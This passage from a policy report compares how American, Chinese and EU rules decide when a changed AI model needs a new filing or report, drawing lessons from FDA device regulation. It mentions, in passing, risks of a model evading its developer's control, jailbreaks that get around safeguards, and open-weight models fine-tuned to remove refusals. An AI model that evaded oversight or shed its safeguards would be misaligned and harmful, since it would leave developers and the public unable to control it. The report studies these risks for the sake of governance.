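|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June | Full version under two names | One joint system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Point version | Its own system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February | Point version of a cheaper model | Its own system card |
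| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Variant for programming | Its own system card |
| Updates to GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 Instant, February to May | Changed model, same name | Entries in release notes |

In these examples, companies published a system card for versions with a new name and a line or a paragraph in the release notes for updates under an old name. The newly named versions may have changed more. Alternatively, companies may decide whether a version is worth documenting based on whether it gets a new name, which marketing staff may influence. The release notes give too little detail to tell which.

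Developers published system cards less consistently in 2025. Anthropic covered Claude Opus 4.1 in an addendum to an existing card. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 when it released the model that April, and a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason would not be enough by itself under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by training compute, not by whether it is the company's best.

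Developers rarely publish their training compute, so when a model launches without a report, outsiders can't tell whether the developer broke the law or trained the model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer does publish a system card, outsiders can't tell whether the law required it. Stating in each card which legal duty it fulfils, if any, would remove most of this uncertainty with very little effort.

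An early dispute under SB 53 concerned what a developer had promised, not a missing or late report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card with the cyber rating. Outsiders have much less to check when a developer decides that a version isn't substantially modified.

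### China's filing before launch

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), written by three lawyers, notes that the final text excludes generative AI that a company uses for research or internal purposes and does not offer to the public. An earlier draft, on which officials received comments, was broader.

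A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people has to go through a security assessment and a filing. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies, separates three procedures that English accounts often merge:

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The algorithm behind an online service, within ten working days of the service starting | National online system |
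| Model filing | A generative AI service with its own model | Provincial office, then the national regulator |
| Registration | A service that directly calls a model someone has already filed | Local office |

China's ten-day limit for notice after release applies to the algorithm filing. Companies must complete the model filing or the registration before they offer a generative AI service to the public, according to the news report *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Officials in Beijing had cut the average time for a model filing to two months by February 2026, when the city had 216 filed models, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

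Registration is a lighter procedure than filing. A company that builds a travel assistant on someone else's filed model registers the assistant locally, and the national regulator does not examine the model again. The assistant must then display the model's name and number where users can see them. China therefore has a public link between a product and the entry for its model, which the American states lack. If the company retrained the model first, it would no longer be calling the filed model directly, so it would presumably need its own filing.

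The official totals have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) those for February. The June totals come from an official notice reproduced in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the August totals from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). For April, Digital Policy Alert reports only the additions, so the totals in that row are the previous totals plus those additions. The additions for July and August are differences between totals.

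| Up to | Filed services | Registered applications | Filings added | Registrations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 | 446 (full year) | 330 (full year) |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 |

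Registrations grew faster than filings over the year, from 46 in the first two months to 224 in September and October. Most new applications in that last period went through the local procedure, which spares the national office much work. The totals are cumulative. In every period with both figures, the total rose by exactly the number of additions, so the regulator doesn't seem to subtract services that have closed. As ABC Color notes, the counts also don't equal the number of models or companies. A hospital's question-answering service counts the same as a leading chatbot.

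### How China treats an upgraded model

Providers must report changes to the information they have filed. The algorithm rules that the Interim Measures refer to allow ten working days from the date of the change. For an algorithm, the filed information includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot with a much better one, the first four can stay the same, and only the self-assessment is clearly out of date.

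The official count suggests that upgrades rarely lead to amendments. The Cyberspace Administration of China had 1,245 services on its list but recorded one changed filing in September and October 2026. If every service had replaced its model once a year and reported it, the regulator would have received about 200 changes in those two months. Some of the listed services may have closed, and others may never change, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

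Alibaba's Qwen model, for example, has apparently stayed under one entry through three years of upgrades. Apple's iPhones for the Chinese market carry the numbers of the filed models they use, and ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) lists them. Qwen's number ends in 20230901, which looks like a date in September 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then. The list doesn't show whether Alibaba amended the entry for any of them.

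Chinese rules do address upgrades outside the filing system. Under a 2024 technical document, providers were to repeat their own safety assessment after an important model update. The document was the basis for a national standard from the market regulator, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which has been in force since November 1, 2025 and sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures. A self-assessment can improve safety, but readers of the public list won't learn from it that the model has changed.

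A change in where a service runs is more visible. In November 2026 Shanghai's regulator announced that Apple Intelligence, which had completed its filing for iPhones in July, was now also filed for tablets and laptops. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a headline that describes these as two new scenarios for the existing service. The public can see that Apple's service has reached other kinds of device, while the Qwen model it draws on still carries a number from 2023. This is reasonable for a system designed to track who speaks to the public and through which channel, but it would work poorly for a registry designed to track what AI can do.

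### Access in stages

Developers often give a model to a few partners weeks or months before they release it to everyone. In California and New York, the report is due when those partners get access, unless they are mainly testing the model, because they are third parties. A bank that uses the model to find weaknesses in its own software is using it for ordinary work, even if it also sends the developer feedback.

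When the developer later opens the same model to the public, the laws do not clearly require anything, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. The report's item on general restrictions would be out of date, but neither law requires the developer to correct it. A company could therefore comply by publishing a report when fifty organisations had access and not updating it after the model reached fifty million people, even if the risk assessment summarised in the report assumed fifty vetted users.

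China's Interim Measures, by contrast, probably don't cover a service for selected businesses as long as the public can't use it, so the developer files before opening the service to the public. This timing fits the point when exposure is greatest but misses an earlier stage when a few well-resourced users may already have the most capable version. A registry could cover both stages by requiring an entry when anyone outside the developer first uses the model, and an amendment when the developer extends access from named partners to the general public.

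If a company files before launch, its registry entry can exist for months before anyone uses the service. Apple completed its filing on July 8, 2026, and Alibaba said in October that Chinese users would get the features in December. If a registry recorded the filing and release dates separately, readers would not mistake one for the other.

### Internal use

Under both American laws' current definitions of "deploy", a developer can use a model inside the company for as long as it likes without deploying it. The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE bill defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation. Under that wording, a developer whose engineers wrote software with an unreleased model would have deployed it. The amended law dropped "to use a frontier model" from the definition.

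SB 53 covers internal use in other ways. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks. Legislators originally planned to make internal assessments public, but changed this as they narrowed the bill. These duties give officials some information about risks inside a company, but don't create a separate public report for each model.

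What counts as "internal" is also unclear, because neither law defines a third party. Employees are presumably not third parties, but a parent or sister company might be. Both laws define "affiliate" for adding up revenue, but neither specifies whether giving a model to an affiliate counts as deployment. If a developer belongs to a large corporate group, this could determine whether thousands of people can use a model without a report.

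### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has clearly deployed the model, since it lets others copy and modify it. But other companies can then fine-tune the weights, remove the model's refusals and publish the result under a new name, and in most cases no one will have to report the new version.

The gap comes from the definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model with 10²³ FLOP has not used that much itself, even though the model's total is above the threshold. It is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to report substantially modified versions. The original developer has made no change, so it has nothing to report either. A modified version with its safeguards removed could be more dangerous than the original and still go unreported.

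A release rule also works badly for models with published weights, because publication can't be undone. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users lost access within about a day. A company that found a similar fault in published weights could publish a corrected version, but copies of the old one would remain in use, so marking it "withdrawn" in a registry would be misleading. There is a good case for requiring developers to file some weeks before publishing weights, since officials cannot usefully react afterward.

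### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general customers and Mythos 5 for approved organisations. The two were in effect one model with different safeguards. Within days, on June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

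Anthropic responded by removing both models for all users. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and the Commerce Department lifted the requirement on June 30. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the original concern about potential jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

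If that account is right, the order shows why a registry needs to record that the two products are related. A jailbreak of Fable matters because it gives ordinary users something closer to Mythos. If each product name had its own entry, possibly with a different risk summary, an official reading the Fable entry might not learn what the model could do without its safeguards. A single entry for their shared weights, however, could hide that most customers were supposed to have access only to the restricted version.

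One entry with a separate record for each set of safeguards would suit this case better. The shared part would hold the training compute and the results of tests run without refusals. Each record would describe who can use that version, what it refuses and how well the refusals resist attack. Anthropic's joint system card already resembles this arrangement, and SB 53 allows it because a report can be part of a larger document.

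The order's wording raises a further problem because the June 30 letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without version numbers. If the licence requirement had stayed in force under those names, it would arguably have covered Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 when Anthropic launched them in November. That would spare officials from writing a new order for every update. But the requirement might not have covered the same models under a different name, and it would have covered a harmless small model sold as a Fable. An order could avoid these problems by citing a registry number, provided the registry had settled which later versions belong to the entry.

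Anthropic restored access on July 1. The state laws probably did not require a new report, since an unchanged model was neither new nor modified. If the company had strengthened Fable's safeguards in the meantime, the need for a report would have depended on whether its own framework treats a change to safeguards as a substantial modification.

### How names and bundles change the count

Developers choose what to call a version, when to launch it and which versions to describe together. Each choice can change the number of entries without changing any model.

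Suppose a developer launches three products on one day: Large, a distilled model called Small, and Large Restricted, which has the same weights as Large but refuses less. The developer later retrains Large and keeps the name, then retrains it again and calls the result Large 1.1.

| The registry opens an entry for | Entries | What it misses or merges |
|---|---|---|
| Each new product name | 4 | Misses the first retraining of Large |
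| Each new set of weights | 4 | Merges Large and Large Restricted |
| Each launch date | 3 | Merges all three original products |
| Each report the developer publishes | 2 | Misses the first retraining and merges the original products |

The last row assumes that the developer writes one joint report for the first launch and treats the first retraining as minor. The first two rules give the same number of entries but list different models, so matching totals don't show that two registries contain the same information. The developer can also change some of these totals through its choice of names and launch dates. If it had called the final version Large again, the first rule would have given three entries, and if it had launched the original products on separate days, the third rule would have given five.

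Bundling affects China's list too. In July 2026 the regulator announced seven generative AI services that run directly on phones, each with its own entry, including Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and services from Huawei and Xiaomi, according to UDN's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？*. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports three more in September, including a second from Xiaomi. Several generations of Qwen, by contrast, appear to share one entry. A single iPhone carries three registry numbers, for Apple's own service, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator.

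A registry can reduce these effects by using the unique version names that McKernon and colleagues propose, if it also gives each set of safeguards its own name and lets several names share an entry. A developer could still file for several versions together, but the entry would show how many versions it covered.

### Whether release is the right moment

The best argument for a release rule is that launches are easy to see. Journalists, customers and competitors notice them, so anyone can compare launches with the reports filed and ask about any that are missing. Checking a compute total or a capability score requires access to the developer's records or its model. The advantage is much smaller when a developer changes a model without announcing it and keeps its name, because users may notice only that the model responds differently.

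Release is also when outside users can first misuse a model or come to rely on it, and when they most need information about it. A rule tied to release produces no entries for training runs that a developer abandons, whereas the EU's notification rule can. A release rule can also cover changes that use very little compute, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero training. If a company made a change like that to a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and released the new version, it would have to consider whether the model was substantially modified.

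The main objection is that the information comes too late to act on. In California the report can appear at the same time as the model, so if it describes a serious danger, people already have access to the model. Supporters can answer that SB 53 was never meant to give officials a veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, and a public report can still inform customers, researchers and courts. That is a fair answer for SB 53, but a government that wants to test models or prepare defences before release needs the information earlier.

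Such a government could require the filing earlier, as China does, but that would delay releases. With an average wait of two months and Anthropic's recent pace of about one launch every 24 days, two or three versions would be waiting at any time if each needed its own filing. China seems to avoid that queue by leaving upgrades under the old entry, but its regulator then loses most of its chance to examine them. A short confidential notice before release would be a reasonable compromise for new models, with exceptions for urgent safety fixes and for returning to an earlier version. Two weeks' notice would be too short to study a model thoroughly, but long enough to ask questions about the developer's tests.

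Internal use is the more serious gap. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which could happen before the model is released. Someone could also steal its weights before release. The confidential summaries that developers send to the state reduce this gap, but they depend on what the company chose to assess. A release rule might also encourage companies to keep their most capable models private for longer, but this effect is probably weak because a report costs so little compared with the revenue from a launch.

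Returning to the original RAISE definition would close the gap but might cover far too much, since engineers try out unfinished versions every day. Both state laws already contain narrower wording, which requires developers' frameworks to address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. A registry could open a confidential entry at that point and make it public on release. It would need a numerical threshold for "extensively," based on a measure such as how many employees can use the model or how much compute the company uses to run it. Developers would object that such entries could reveal their product plans, which is a reason to keep the entries confidential until release. The internal summaries California receives are already protected from public records requests.

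## Amendments, periodic reports and pre-agreed changes

A registry can keep nearly all changes to a model under its existing entry and handle them through amendments, regular reports or plans agreed in advance. Officials then don't have to decide whether each changed model is new, but they still have to decide which changes a developer must report, how soon, and who checks the changes it decides not to report. The EU needs such a system for AI models because its lifecycle rule treats all of a developer's later work on a pre-training run as part of the same model. The FDA has used such a system for medical devices for decades.

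### When a developer must update its Model Report

Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, although signing is not conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments for models with systemic risk. The main commitment is to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market.

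The report describes each version the developer offers, gives test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so it sets some of its own triggers for later updates. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because it cannot plan a laboratory experiment without expert help. If a later version could plan one without that help, the developer would have to update the report.

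One report can cover many different versions of a model. According to the Code's glossary, these versions can be "fine-tuned for different purposes" or have different tools or safeguards. In assessing risk, developers must consider the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. An update to a restricted version can therefore matter for the whole report.

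A developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its explanation "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come true;
- "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially", for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
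- the way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed materially;
- "serious incidents and/or near misses" have occurred with this model or a similar one;
- new test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

("Affordances" are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as browsing the web.)

The last two grounds can apply even when the developer has changed nothing. If researchers find a much better way to measure hacking ability, an old report may need an update. Neither a compute trigger nor a release trigger would require that update. But a model can improve greatly at school mathematics without weakening the argument that it is safe, so the report may not need an update. This approach suits an office concerned with severe risks but is less useful to officials who want a current description of the model.

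It is debatable whether OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, would have required a new report before launch. The model's propensities had changed, but OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the decision depends on what the developer looked for. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose and justify in their safety frameworks, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute. The European Commission mentions a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, meant to help developers apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on some worked examples.

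### Deadlines and fixed intervals

The deadlines depend on why the report needs updating.

| Situation | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | Complete the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change |
| It learns of other grounds, such as an incident | Complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" |
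| It has approved an updated report internally | Give the AI Office access within five business days |
| The model is among its most capable on the market | Provide an updated report at least every six months |

If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit a report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends an interim version that explains why the risks are acceptable. If the 15 days are added to the usual five, the full update can arrive four weeks after the developer approved it. At Anthropic's recent pace of launches, the next model could be out before officials had the full report on the last change.

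Assessing a changed model before release is a bigger burden than filing the update. A deliberate change that requires an update also requires a full risk assessment, although the developer need not repeat parts that are still valid. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the tests in such an assessment. A company that updates a model every month would have almost no time between assessments if every update counted as material, so it has a strong reason to conclude that most updates are not material.

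The six-month rule limits the effect of those decisions. A developer might make five updates, each too small to need a report, and still have to account for their combined effect at the end of six months. The developer can skip the periodic report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified. The rule stops applying once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

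Each updated report must include a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. This gives officials a history of the model, which the public lists and release notes mostly don't provide. The public may see little of this history, because developers have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

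Model Reports also describe in general terms how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This could help the AI Office plan its work, but the developer isn't asking for permission and can change its plans.

Developers also record smaller changes under the Code's separate transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs. They update their technical documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The AI Office can request the documentation but does not receive each revision automatically.

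### The lighter path for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid some of this work by comparing its model with an older "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

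The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" compared with the reference model.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Minor gains don't count if they cause no material increase in risk.
3. There are "no known differences in the model's characteristics" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reason to expect one.

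The comparison applies to each risk separately. The Code names four risks that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model could qualify for the lighter path on weapons but need full treatment on cyberattacks because a recent update made it better at programming.

The developer of a qualifying model does not need to use outside evaluators for the risk in question or give independent researchers free access to study it after release. The developer must still file a Model Report and justify in it the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

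This path would suit compressed copies and modest updates, which make up much of what developers release. Its weak point is that it allows minor gains, which can add up. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a cyber benchmark and the next three versions score 62, 64 and 66. Each two-point gain may look minor, but the last version scores six points above the assessed model. The Code mostly prevents this because a reference model must have completed a full assessment, so a version that skipped parts of it should not qualify, though the text could say so more plainly. Models from before July 2025 are an exception, since they can serve as references without having gone through the process. A frontier model released in late 2026 will usually score well above them, so the exception mainly helps less capable models.

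### Pre-agreed changes in the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate system for high-risk AI products, such as tools that rank job applicants. Before selling one, a provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains how this system treats later changes to a product.

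Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The law then treats the product as new and requires another assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a product that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance and documented them.

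CERRE gives the example of a shop chain that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the chain starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it retrains the tool every year on recent applications, whether that is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the first assessment allowed for it. The same is true if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. An update that needs no new entry for the frontier model could therefore require new assessments for products built on it.

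Providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, because they will then have fewer changes to reassess later. CERRE's paper suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and notes that the check would itself be a burden. The suggestion deserves some weight because it runs against the interests of companies that update their products often, and several of CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The paper's author is solely responsible for its content.

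A change made under an agreed plan can improve one product and still cause problems in another that depends on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn staff when a patient gets worse. The second system uses the first system's risk score to set its alarm. The first provider then retrains its system under an agreed plan to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Many more products can depend on a single frontier model, and its developer cannot know them all.

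These rules remain largely untested, since the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. They are also hard to apply to general-purpose models because, as CERRE points out, such models have no initial assessment for a defined purpose. Planning changes in advance is difficult too, because nobody can yet predict how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note. A developer can therefore commit to a limit on extra compute, such as 1%, but not to a similar limit on how much the model will change.

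### The FDA's question for changed devices

American rules for medical devices have been in use for much longer. Most devices that need a review reach the market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company then needs a new 510(k) if it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to the intended use. Because the rule says "could", the company cannot wait for evidence of harm before submitting.

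Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software, a company usually needs no new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or restores a medical device to its cleared specification. For any other change, the company asks whether it creates or alters a risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how the device performs its medical task. The company should consider changes both separately and together, and compare the result with the device in its latest cleared submission, so that small changes made since then are counted together.

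If the answer is no, the company keeps a written record of its reasoning. The FDA does not receive the record but can read it during an inspection. This avoids many filings, but a company's wrong decision can go unnoticed for years. Olympus began selling a redesigned medical scope in the United States in 2010 after deciding that it needed no new clearance. The FDA later disagreed. It cleared a modified version in January 2016, after hospitals had linked such scopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections.

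The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. A company changes an approved device by filing a supplement to the original approval through one of several FDA routes.

| Route | Typical change | When the company can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | Major redesign or new use that needs substantial clinical data | After approval |
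| 180-day supplement | Significant change to design, materials or software | After approval |
| Real-time supplement | Minor design or software change, which the FDA and company discuss at a meeting | After approval |
| Special supplement | Labelling or quality-control change that improves safety | Before approval, once the FDA confirms receipt |
| 30-day notice | Change to the manufacturing process | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
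| Annual report | Minor change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

A registry of AI models could borrow the special supplement. A developer that found a way around its model's safeguards could fix the flaw at once and file the amendment afterwards. If it had to wait for officials, users would be exposed for longer.

Most of the FDA's work on approved high-risk devices concerns changes. In recent years it has approved a few dozen original applications a year, compared with well over a thousand supplements and notices. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, in a 2014 *JAMA* article, counted 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements approved for implanted heart devices between 1979 and 2012, which is about 76 supplements for each original, with a median of 50 per device.

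The supplement system linked those changes to the right device, but it did not always catch dangerous ones. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the American market in 2004 through a supplement, without a new clinical trial. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture. An amendment can therefore carry as much risk as a new product, so the amount of testing should depend on the change rather than the type of filing.

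### Change plans for AI devices

Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve changes before a company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

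Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let it release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided each version finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would need a new submission.

This arrangement partly answers Pacchiardi and colleagues, because the company doesn't have to predict what retraining will do. It measures the result and discards any version outside the limits. A frontier developer could make a similar agreement with a regulator. It could keep training a listed model without filing each time, provided every version scored below agreed limits on cyber and biology tests when given the same tools customers have.

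The comparison with devices fails in other ways, though. A stroke detector has one task, so it is clear what to test. A general-purpose model has no single task, and a plan would cover only the dangers its writers foresaw. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed a plan based on hacking and biology. Some users of AI models also look for ways around the safeguards, whereas patients rarely try to make a medical device do harm.

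A company also follows its change plan because the FDA reviewed the original device and could have refused it. Most AI schemes do not require approval, so a developer that dislikes a plan's terms can release its model and file the usual report. The EU comes closer because the AI Office can demand information and the Commission can impose fines, but neither approves each model before release. Without some power to refuse, a regulator would have to offer developers something, such as fewer periodic reports, in return for accepting limits.

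### Filing by developer

A registry can also avoid adding an entry each time a model changes by listing companies instead of models. New York does this with its disclosure statement, which large frontier developers must renew every two years. The first statements are not due until January 1, 2027, so any list compiled before then would be incomplete. At its recent pace, Anthropic would make about 30 launches between statements and would not have to mention any model in either statement. Information about individual models has to come from the reports that developers publish at deployment.

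California's company-level duty covers unreleased models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports in writing. One summary can cover several models, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether a changed version counts as a new model. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so officials may not hear about a model it hasn't assessed.

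Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and argue that regulation of frontier AI should depend mainly on the company. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggests that the rules could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

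Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on OpenAI's o1, which came out in the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it did better when it had more time to think. Its smaller relative, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, but they don't think anyone has found a better property to use.

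They also argue that the definition of training compute will keep getting harder to apply. Suppose a developer uses a listed model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A legislator would have to decide whether the first model's duties also apply to the second. States could decide differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another. A company's yearly spending, by contrast, does not change when it renames or retrains a model.

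They also argue that some dangers are not tied to any one model. A spy might steal a company's valuable training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. They compare AI with banking and insurance, where American law often regulates the company because its products change quickly. The argument is persuasive for security and internal controls, which would be hard to describe in a registry of models.

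The objection to listing only companies is that the regulator may lose track of individual models. If hospitals report dangerous advice from a chatbot, officials need to know which version gave it, what tests the developer ran on that version and which other products use it. A company's entry would not include this information. Insurance is also an imperfect precedent, because many American states license the insurer and still require it to file the wording and prices of individual policies.

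Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a system that centres on companies but leaves room for some duties about models. That is probably the best form of their proposal. Spending can determine which companies have to report, but those companies would still need a rule for when an updated model requires a new report. The proposal also leaves out small companies that modify a powerful model at little cost.

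### A database of modifications

Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary databases in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Original developers would deposit unmodified copies of their models in the first, and companies that modify those models would record the main features of their versions in the second. The EU's existing database holds only descriptions of high-risk systems.

The stored copies would help settle who caused a fault. Hacker and Holweg describe an insurer that adapts a chatbot to decide who can get car insurance, and the adapted chatbot turns out to discriminate. Investigators would run the same test on the original model. If it also discriminated, its developer would be responsible; otherwise, the problem would lie in the insurer's changes. The stored copy would also give a registry a fixed baseline when testers introduce new questions.

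Hacker and Holweg consider this technically feasible because model files range from gigabytes to terabytes, although the training data would be too large and sensitive to upload. They pay less attention to theft. A single store of many companies' most capable models would be a very attractive target for thieves, and the Code of Practice requires developers to work hard to protect those same files. It would be safer for each developer to keep its own copy and for the registry to hold a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would reveal any later change.

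Courts could encourage deposits by presuming that the original model was at fault if its developer had not registered a copy. Hacker and Holweg say this would need new legislation, and that a developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence, including evidence shown confidentially to a neutral party.

They would also give companies that modify models two levels of duty instead of an all-or-nothing status. A company would assess the risks before making a substantial modification. For a minor one, it would analyse the consequences internally and keep a record, much like the note on file for a medical device. Their test for "substantial" combines the compute threshold with a review of who could be harmed and how. Fine-tuning on risky data could therefore count as substantial even if it used very little compute. They would normally treat a new system prompt as minor unless it introduced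 a major risk.

This would cover many cases that the one-third rule misses, but it would require a great deal of judgement from small companies, some of which have no one trained to exercise it. The registry of modified models has a simpler weakness, in that joining would be voluntary. Careful companies might join to reassure their customers, but a group that had removed a model's safeguards to sell it to criminals would have no reason to record the change.

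## Finding changes that were not filed

Even under a mandatory rule, a developer may fail to file because it misjudged a change or hoped nobody would notice. If officials can't check, a registry contains only the filings that developers choose to make. Officials can look for missing filings by testing a service from outside or by inspecting the company's records. Both methods require them to be able to tell one version from another.

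### What identifies a version

The most exact identifier is a hash, a digital fingerprint that a registry could keep instead of a copy of the model. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so a developer could file it without revealing the model. An inspector could later calculate the hash of the weights on the company's servers and compare it with the one filed.

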